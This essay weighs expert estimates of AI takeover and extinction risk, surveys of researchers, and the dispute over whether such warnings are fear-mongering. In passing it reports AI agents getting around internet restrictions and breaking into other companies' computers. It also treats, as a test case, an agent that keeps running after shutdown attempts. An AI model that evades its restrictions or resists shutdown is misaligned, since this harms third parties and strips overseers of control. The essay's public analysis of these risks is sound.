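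He does seem to have become more worried, however. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in two months he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from one half to about two-thirds. On the podcast he attributed the change to AI systems' recent results in mathematics and computer science and to METR's report on Anthropic, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

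Christiano also told his Toronto audience that most of them would most likely die because of an AI accident. AI could be the most likely cause of death even if the chance were below 50%. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, and deaths from AI would lower that share, so AI would become the most likely cause if it accounted for a little over 20%. That is still a startling figure, but he was talking about the rest of his listeners' lives, not the next three years.

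The table sets the main claims side by side. Amodei's 25% comes from a public interview in September 2025.

| Who and when | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | Three decades | None stated | 10–20% |
| Bengio, 2023 | A catastrophic outcome | None stated | None stated | Around 20% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | None stated | Someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Nearly certain |
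| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm is able to take over the internet | 6–12 months | Progress keeps accelerating | "Could" |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None stated | "Could" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
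| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| Christiano, 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build as quickly and easily as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |

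A takeover need not kill anyone, so Christiano's figures are not estimates of extinction, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. News reports have mixed up other rows in the table. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* shortens Hubinger's ten-year forecast to "by the end of the decade", less than half as long, and says that he has left Anthropic. The headline of NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026) suggests that Hinton warned of a loss of control within three years, but the text attributes the estimate to Christiano.

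### What the estimates are worth

An insurer can put the chance of a house fire at 1 in 300 by counting past fires. There have been no AI takeovers to count, and Christiano says there are no similar past events to compare them with, so an estimate of 10% expresses only how strongly a person expects one. According to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang complained that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science". That is true if he means that the estimate isn't based on measurement, but an estimate of zero wouldn't be either.

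Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Their objection is stronger against a law that takes effect at 10% but not at 9% than against using the probabilities to compare opinions. "High risk" might mean 2% to one expert and 60% to another, and with numbers readers can at least tell whether the two disagree.

Anyone can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance. A forecast of a single catastrophe is much harder to test. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk of an AI takeover is 10% a year and that it is zero. A calm year should lower their confidence in the 10% view only from 50% to 47%, because calm was likely on either view. After ten calm years, it should be about 26%. A calm 2027 would therefore do little to settle the disagreement between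 Christiano and his critics.

### What larger groups of experts think

The people who make headlines may be unusually worried, so a survey of a wider group is useful. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those it contacted, 2,778 people, replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents estimated the chance of such an outcome resulting specifically from people being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%.

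That is the wrong way round, since losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause a disaster. Experts are evidently as sensitive to wording as the public. The low response rate also makes the results uncertain. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of those who answered saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. On the extreme assumption that none of the majority who didn't respond would have agreed, the true share would be only 6% to 8%.

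In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting shorter-term events, argued with AI experts for months. The two groups' views barely converged.

| Group | Event | Period | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | None stated | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | None stated | 10% |
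| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |

Christiano's 4% for a single year is higher than the figure the tournament's AI experts gave for the rest of the century, though he was estimating a broader event. The experts also answered before ChatGPT was released, and many may have changed their minds since. But the surveys show that before the incidents of 2026, worry about extinction was common among AI researchers, while belief in a large risk within three years was not.

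Other people put the risk at almost nothing. LeCun has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator with a background in investment banking, puts the risk up to 2050 at "literally zero" in Shapira, *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He argues that AI companies compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre, which would keep any one system from taking control of the future. He also sees a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have exchanged all human bodies for silicon. Many worried people would call that a catastrophe, so he disagrees with them partly about what counts as doom.

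### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In his 2001 paper "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at their arguments, credentials, interests, biases and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each of them.

A non-expert cannot check most of the arguments, such as whether the feedback from automated research is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Goldman thought that novices could still learn something from how well each expert answers the other's objections. Christiano does well on this test because he states conditions, admits doubts and cites evidence that others can dispute. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor also do well because they have written down where they agree with their opponents. Yudkowsky and Soares are less convincing because their near-certainty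 requires every step of a long argument to hold. The claim of "literally zero" has the same fault, because a market can fail.

Even careful argument may not settle the disagreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not spend weeks studying each other's reasons. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Over the next thousand years, their median estimates for a very bad outcome were much closer, at roughly 40% and 30%, so much of their disagreement was about timing. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, she finds that people's views on the risk closely follow how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology, and that each side has an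 explanation for why the other is systematically wrong.

Counting experts helps only if they think for themselves. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers repeat whatever he believes, so a thousand followers add nothing to his word. Hinton does think for himself, but he told reporters in November that Christiano's lectures had scared him with talk of AI overtaking people within 18 months. He said he used to scare people by saying it might happen within ten years. He planned to pass Christiano's warning on to European leaders that week. Christiano had drawn partly on METR, and METR had drawn on Anthropic's private data. A prime minister who heard the same warning from Anthropic, METR, Christiano and Hinton might count four sources when much of the recent evidence came from one company.

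A related problem is that people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so agreement among safety researchers partly reflects who applied. The leading companies began in a similar way. In the Persuasion interview, Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, says Hassabis met his co-founder Shane Legg at a lecture on safety, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each began with people who wanted to be safer than an existing laboratory. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, says the company's more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. They may know more, or they may have joined early because they were already worried.

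Selection doesn't explain everyone who is warning. Coxon worked on making models more capable, and Hinton spent most of his career making neural networks more intelligent. Selection also affects the sceptics, because a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy is unlikely to spend years studying how to control it. Some sceptics may therefore be rejecting arguments they have never examined closely.

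Non-experts can't settle the matter by credentials either. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award split two to one over the danger. They won for work on how neural networks learn, but a forecast of AI takeover also depends on computer security, economics and politics. Christiano's experience is more relevant, since he helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. Superforecasters know how to estimate probabilities but may know little about AI.

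Both sides also have interests at stake. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, thinks some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing" before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Infobae relays Gizmodo's point that some AI safety groups raise money and benefit from urgency. Huang's company would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to speak, which is evidence that he is sincere but not that he is right.

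Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. Here they count against confidence of every kind, as several forecasts show.

- In 2016 Hinton suggested that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. He now admits that he was wrong by about a factor of three.
- Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He says that this came true at Anthropic, but thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, judges the prediction "clearly wrong" for the world at large.
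- In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.
- Christiano says his most obvious error has been to expect slower progress than actually happened.

People who watch AI closely have often expected it to change jobs and offices sooner than it did, while many forecasters have underestimated how fast its abilities would grow. A non-expert should therefore doubt anyone who is sure that AI will stop improving, and anyone who gives a short deadline for it to transform the world. None of these forecasts was about an AI takeover, so they are only indirect evidence about that risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts from its tournament after three years, the most accurate participants were neither more nor less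 worried about extinction than the rest.

### Does disagreement make the fear less reasonable?

Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of a particular catastrophe within a given period at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. A non-expert who does not know which group is right can average the two estimates, weighting each by how much she trusts the group that made it.

| Trust in the 10% group | Trust in the 0.1% group | Resulting estimate |
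|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 5% |
| 20% | 80% | about 2% |
| 10% | 90% | about 1% |
| 1% | 99% | about 0.2% |

Disagreement among experts should therefore leave a non-expert less worried than the alarmed experts, but not as calm as the sceptics unless she is almost sure the alarmed experts are wrong. If she trusts the sceptics nine times as much as the alarmed experts, her estimate of the risk is still about 1%, roughly ten times the sceptics' figure.

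This kind of averaging favours the higher number. Another common method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 1% even with equal trust, because it treats 10% and 0.1% as equally far from the truth in opposite directions. Simple averaging makes more sense if one group is basically right and the other basically wrong, while the geometric mean is better if both are making noisy guesses at the same quantity. Nobody knows which description fits the experts on AI, so a non-expert who trusts both groups equally could defend anything from 1% to 5%.

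There is no formula for how much a non-expert should trust these warnings. If a stranger announced that a new telephone network had a 10% chance of killing everyone, nobody would need to trust him even 1%. The people warning about AI deserve more trust than that, though not complete trust. Some of them built the technology, and the incidents of 2026 support parts of their argument. However, they share much of their evidence and have no measurements of the final step, from a brief loss of control to a permanent one.

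People can also doubt the dates without doubting the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks AI able to transform the world is probably a decade away, yet in *toby ord on where agi timelines go wrong* (2026) he warns against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Someone who accepts his dates over Christiano's has much less reason to fear next year, but should still want companies and governments to use the extra time.

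## Is it fair to call the warnings fear-mongering?

In autumn 2026 several prominent critics accused people who warn about AI of frightening the public without good reason. This charge combines three claims: that the warnings are false, that the people giving them are insincere, and that the warnings do harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a warning can be true even if the person giving it is insincere, and an honest mistake can still do harm.

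Jensen Huang makes all three claims. In September, Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Hong (2026) takes its headline, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, from his explanation of why anyone would say otherwise. Days later, Huang called the predictions "hurtful", according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). Mint reports that President Trump has called fears about the dangers of AI a hoax, which implies deceit as well as error.

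Yann LeCun, by contrast, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of bad judgement, not of lying. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the warnings were "incredibly destructive" and that Amodei was "completely deluded". He also called Amodei honest, according to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) also accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger acted in good faith, but he writes that they had little evidence and that such claims draw attention away from present harms. His essay *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how the news media decide who counts as an expert on AI. Mhairi Aitken, formerly of the Alan Turing Institute, is more suspicious.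 In a New Scientist article that Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic, she says that stories about superintelligence lack concrete evidence, set off waves of mass panic and serve the companies' interests.

### Does a motive make a warning false?

Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, claims that everyone telling this story "is selling you something". Even if that is true, the warnings could still be correct. Suppose a man who sells smoke alarms tells every householder that her wiring is dangerous. His warning is no evidence about any particular house, so it shouldn't change what a householder believes about her own. But she shouldn't conclude that her wiring is sound either, because she would need an electrician to check that.

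Ball's second essay describes extinction by AI as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The industry may well be the reason the story is in the news so much, but it didn't come up with the idea. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener described machines slipping out of human control decades before any company sold chatbots.

A claim that there is no risk needs as much support as a claim that the risk is high. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". This uncertainty weakens Huang's 0% as much as Hinton's 10%. A few years without a disaster also prove little, so anyone who puts the risk near zero has to base the argument on how the systems work and how people manage them.

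LeCun argues this way. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told a meeting in Seoul on 12 October that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity. He also said that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear suddenly, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. Coxon and Hubinger would agree about today's AI but dispute that progress will be gradual, because they fear AI that speeds up its own development. The comparison with jets supports their case as much as LeCun's. Jets became safe because regulators imposed strict standards and investigators studied every crash, but nobody could investigate a permanent loss of control and then fix the fault.

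People can check Aitken's argument. She says that if anything as powerful as superintelligence were close, we would have seen signs of it, and that models are not improving themselves in a self-reinforcing loop. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. That is at least a possible sign, though far from proof of an intelligence explosion. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, quoted in the same article, thinks the risk has not changed much despite the technical progress. He still considers it small but real, and worth planning for today.

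The editorial in The Korea Times points out that several large reviews of AI found no expert consensus that extinction is likely. That is a fair correction to anyone who claims such a consensus, but it doesn't mean experts agree that AI is safe.

Both sides also claim to have made better predictions. Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein that the doomers' record was "literally horrible". In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says that a small group of worried experts has been right for ten years while sceptics kept predicting that AI would stop improving. Bregman is judging forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and their accuracy is only indirect evidence about catastrophe. So far critics have shown that the gravest warnings are unproven, as the more careful people making them admit, but not that they are false.

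### What the companies stand to gain

Readers can reasonably ask who profits from a warning. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023) advised readers to look past what each camp in the AI debate says, because the debate is also a contest over power and resources. Anthropic's founders have a great deal at stake. On 18 November the company raised $81.31 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Forbes calculated that Amodei's 1.3% stake was worth $19.8 billion at the offer price, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

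Critics think the warnings attract investors because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. In May LeCun told people not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", as Fortune (2026) reported. He was talking mainly about warnings of mass unemployment, but the same reasoning applies to warnings of extinction. By October he was calling talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both descriptions could be true, since warnings that impress investors may repel voters. Anthropic's shares sold for more than the company had originally asked, so the warnings evidently did not scare investors off, but they may not have attracted them either. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown by $10 billion in October alone, which would attract investors even without the warnings.

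The critics also disagree about what the companies want from governments. Huang says they are asking for relief from existing laws. According to Perfil, LeCun fears that alarm leads to new laws that stifle small start-ups and freely shared software. Aitken thinks companies call for a slowdown to look responsible and so discourage legislators from acting. A company might want any of these things, but if a request for more law, less law or no new law would equally count as proof of a hidden motive, the request is not really evidence of one.

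Amodei's proposals partly support each critic's case. Putting outside evaluators inside every leading company would burden them all, but small rivals more than Anthropic. Letting companies agree on safety standards without breaking competition law would give them relief from existing law, as Huang says. The Korea Times' editorial considers such exemptions worse than standards that companies agree on under government supervision. Rogoyski also suspects that AI companies cannot keep up their present spending and would welcome an official slowdown because it would let them save money without falling behind competitors.

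### Evidence that they mean it

Warnings are easy to make, so what people gave up is better evidence of their sincerity. Coxon left his job at Anthropic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Others who gave warnings never had an AI company to promote. Wiener was a mathematician. One DT Next columnist had long avoided the subject because it seemed premature or even like scaremongering, and took it up only after the incidents of July.

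A slowdown would also cost the founders money. If it reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amodei would lose about $2 billion. But he asked for a slowdown that his rivals would share, which would cost him much less than stopping alone.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence, because each company paused without waiting for the other. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped training its most capable models with tools after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Companies competing this closely would be unlikely to give up weeks of training if they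 thought the danger was a publicity stunt.

However, these pauses followed break-ins for which the companies might be liable, and any firm might stop work after its product damaged someone else's property. The pauses are good evidence that the companies fear another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but much weaker evidence that the same executives expect AI to kill everyone.

Anthropic's share prospectus is another test of whether the company's warnings are sincere. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages list risks, and one passage warns that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX used 38 pages for its risks. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI, a little-known website, had argued that Anthropic could talk about extinction with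 little consequence until its directors had to sign a legal document on the subject.

The prospectus is weaker evidence than that argument suggests. The law requires companies to disclose risks, and lawyers have good reason to list too many, because investors can sue over a danger the company left out but seldom over one that never came. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, as saying that long lists are common. Once Amodei had publicly warned of catastrophe, leaving it out of the prospectus would have been risky, whatever he privately believed. Still, the filing shows that Anthropic gives investors much the same account it gives the public. If the company were inventing the danger for publicity, one might expect it to tell investors something more reassuring.

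### The critics' interests

The same questions apply to the critics. Nvidia's market value has risen with the demand for AI, so in September its chief executive had an obvious reason to oppose a slowdown. LeCun runs AMI Labs, which is developing a kind of AI that he says will replace language models, so he competes with the companies whose warnings he dismisses. He would also gain if the public came to see language models as neither clever nor dangerous. Trump has promised voters that America will win the race with China.

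None of this refutes them. LeCun was already calling fears of extinction "preposterous" in June 2023 (Fortune, 2023), years before he founded AMI Labs. He worked for Meta then, which had its own interest, but he has kept the same opinion after changing employers, so it is probably sincere. Consistency is also evidence of sincerity for the people who give the warnings. Ball has no comparable commercial stake, and his objections have to be judged on their content.

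### Can a company warn and keep building?

Many people find it hard to believe that anyone would build a machine they think might kill them. Stuart Russell says in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that people inside AI companies tell him they don't know how to control such systems. They also tell him they aren't really working on it, because they have to release the next version before their competitors do.

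Suppose two companies are racing to build advanced AI, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If both slowed down, it would fall to 3%. If only one slowed down, it would fall only to 9%, because the other would carry on, and the careful company would lose its customers and its influence over the industry. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe could therefore reasonably keep building while calling on everyone to slow down together.

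The problem with this defence is that every company can use it by truthfully pointing to the others. It also depends on the company's own guess about how much difference stopping would make, and people whose fortunes depend on continuing will tend to guess low. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it one of the leaders in the race, which presumably intensified the race by making OpenAI hurry. Sam Altman warned on the day of Anthropic's share sale that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*.

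A company in a race can still choose how to use its own resources. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Safety research may need more people and fewer computers than other research, so the figure doesn't prove much. But such a small share is hard to reconcile with the belief that a safety failure could kill everyone, and the race only partly explains it.

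The example also suggests how to tell a trapped company from an insincere one. Both would keep building while calling for a joint slowdown, but only the trapped company should welcome a rule that binds every company and inspectors to check compliance. Anthropic let METR's evaluators in but kept much of their evidence from the public, and the White House accord it signed is voluntary. Until governments offer a binding agreement, nobody can know which companies would accept one.

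### Do the warnings distract people from present harms?

Ball thinks politicians should worry about fraud, child abuse images, stolen artistic work and fake videos that corrupt elections. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who calls talk of existential threats a convenient smokescreen for real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it as one. Researchers can test whether such talk draws attention away from those dangers.

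Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis later. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry.

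This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on extinction. The American polls of 2026 are consistent with this evidence, since far more people saw a high risk of hacking or job losses than of extinction. But reading a few headlines is different from following months of news coverage, and the experiments measured only the concern of ordinary people. Parliaments have limited time to debate AI and newspapers have limited front-page space, so discussion of extinction could crowd out discussion of fraud in either place even if every voter still cared about both.

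Ball's argument about blame is stronger. News reports said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", and he complains that Amodei wrote about the agents as if they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. Such language can make people forget that a company chose to switch off the safeguards and failed to watch what happened. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether warnings have this effect. A writer can easily avoid it, though, by saying both that the agents broke their instructions and that OpenAI was responsible for them.

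### Distress and bad policy

LeCun told Axios that a small proportion of high school students had become depressed because of stories about AI (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). Huang fears that such talk could discourage young people from going to college. Both men offered only impressions, and they were describing somewhat different problems. A student who skips college because she expects AI to take the jobs is reacting to a forecast about work, so ending the warnings about extinction would not reassure her.

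Forlini summarises a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute have sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they fear their work could cause serious harm. LeCun thinks that "paranoia" is leading such people into poor decisions. Their distress is strong evidence that they are sincere, since people do not usually seek counselling over a fear they are faking for marketing, but it does not show that they are right about AI.

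A warning isn't wrong just because it distresses people. A doctor who finds a tumour has to tell the patient, but would be at fault for exaggerating the danger or for leaving the patient with no idea what to do next. Many public warnings about AI have the second fault, since they tell ordinary people that they may soon die without suggesting anything useful they could do about it.

Fear can also produce bad laws, especially when someone simplifies a warning before it reaches a legislature. In September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent systems. According to UnHerd (2026), he claimed that the heads of AI companies put the chance that AI "ends all human life" at 10% to 25%. If the 25% is Amodei's, the claim is wrong, because his estimate also included disasters that people would survive. A legislator might have good reasons to support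 the bill but should not rely on that number.

Reassurance can just as easily lead to bad laws, or to none. If Huang is wrong and governments believe him, they will do too little, and that mistake may be harder to reverse than an unnecessary rule. Some measures make sense whether or not he is right. In an editorial arguing against panic, the Korea Times still calls for companies to disclose dangerous capabilities to the government, and for clear rules on who pays for damage, public money for testing, and better protection for power and water systems.

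### Three earlier alarms

People who call the warnings fear-mongering often mention earlier alarms that came to nothing.

| Alarm | What people feared | What they did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics | Paused some experiments, then met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety rules | No such outbreak; regulators later relaxed most of the rules |
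| The Year 2000 bug | Computers that stored years as two digits would read 2000 as 1900 and fail | Spent hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide on repairs | Few serious failures |
| GPT-2, 2019 | People would use a language model to mass-produce fake news and spam | OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse and released it |

When people take precautions and no disaster follows, the precautions may have worked, or there may never have been a danger. The outcome is the same either way, so a family that vaccinates its children and never sees measles has learned almost nothing about whether measles is dangerous. To find out, one has to look at what happened where people took no precautions, or test the danger directly.

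Scientists tested the feared danger of recombinant DNA directly. In the late 1970s, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice almost never became infected. Results like this gave regulators a reason to relax the rules. The original fear had been too great, but scientists could not have known that in 1974, and they paused their experiments for only about eight months.

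The Year 2000 bug was real. Programmers found and repaired faulty dates, but some faults got through. At a hospital in Sheffield, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them the wrong result in a screening test for Down's syndrome. But countries such as Italy, which started late and spent far less than Britain or the United States, also had few serious problems. They may have depended less on computers, or have benefited from software that other countries had already repaired. Still, their experience suggests that some of the money spent elsewhere was wasted. The people who raised the alarm were right about the bug but probably exaggerated the harm that the smaller faults would have done if left unrepaired.

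GPT-2 is the closest comparison, partly because Amodei helped to lead research at OpenAI at the time. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity then too. Two graduate students built and released a copy of the model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released its own, and no flood of fake news followed, so OpenAI was too worried about GPT-2. But machine-written spam and fake reviews did become common once better models were available, so the danger was real but came several years later than OpenAI feared. The episode is better evidence that Amodei is sincere than that he can predict when a danger will arrive.

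In all three cases people could find out afterwards whether they had been too cautious. The same is true of limited dangers from AI, such as agents breaking into other companies' computers, where the alarm has already proved partly right, but not of a permanent loss of control, because people who heeded the warnings couldn't see what would have happened if they had ignored them. We can still learn from the biologists, who began with strict rules, did experiments to test whether the rules were necessary, and relaxed them when the results were reassuring. A similar approach to AI would limit what agents may do until their developers passed specific tests.

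### Telling a warning from fear-mongering

To give the public a useful warning, a speaker should say how sure they are, give reasons that other experts can check, describe the danger without exaggerating it, and tell people what to do. A warning that meets none of these conditions is fear-mongering in effect, even if the speaker is sincere. Someone who offers reassurance should meet the same standard.

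Coxon's resignation post offers readers almost no help in judging whether he and his colleagues were right to fear AI. He gave no probability that AI would kill everyone. Fortune (2026) complained that he provided no emails, screenshots or specific examples, and proposed no law or other remedy. He claimed that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" without explaining why AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he didn't say until a later interview that current models pose no risk of extinction. His claim that people building AI share his fear was true and important, and it was easier to check. Hubinger publicly agreed with it.

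Huang is better on remedies in his statement to CBS. He wants companies to put more engineering effort into safety and verification, wants the authorities to hold them to existing laws, and says nobody should release an unsafe product. He is also more restrained than his critics sometimes suggest, because his "0% chance" refers to the world ending in 2030. But he admits no uncertainty about that. He could have said that an AI catastrophe by 2030 was very unlikely and named something that would change his mind, such as an agent that kept running after its developers tried to shut it down.
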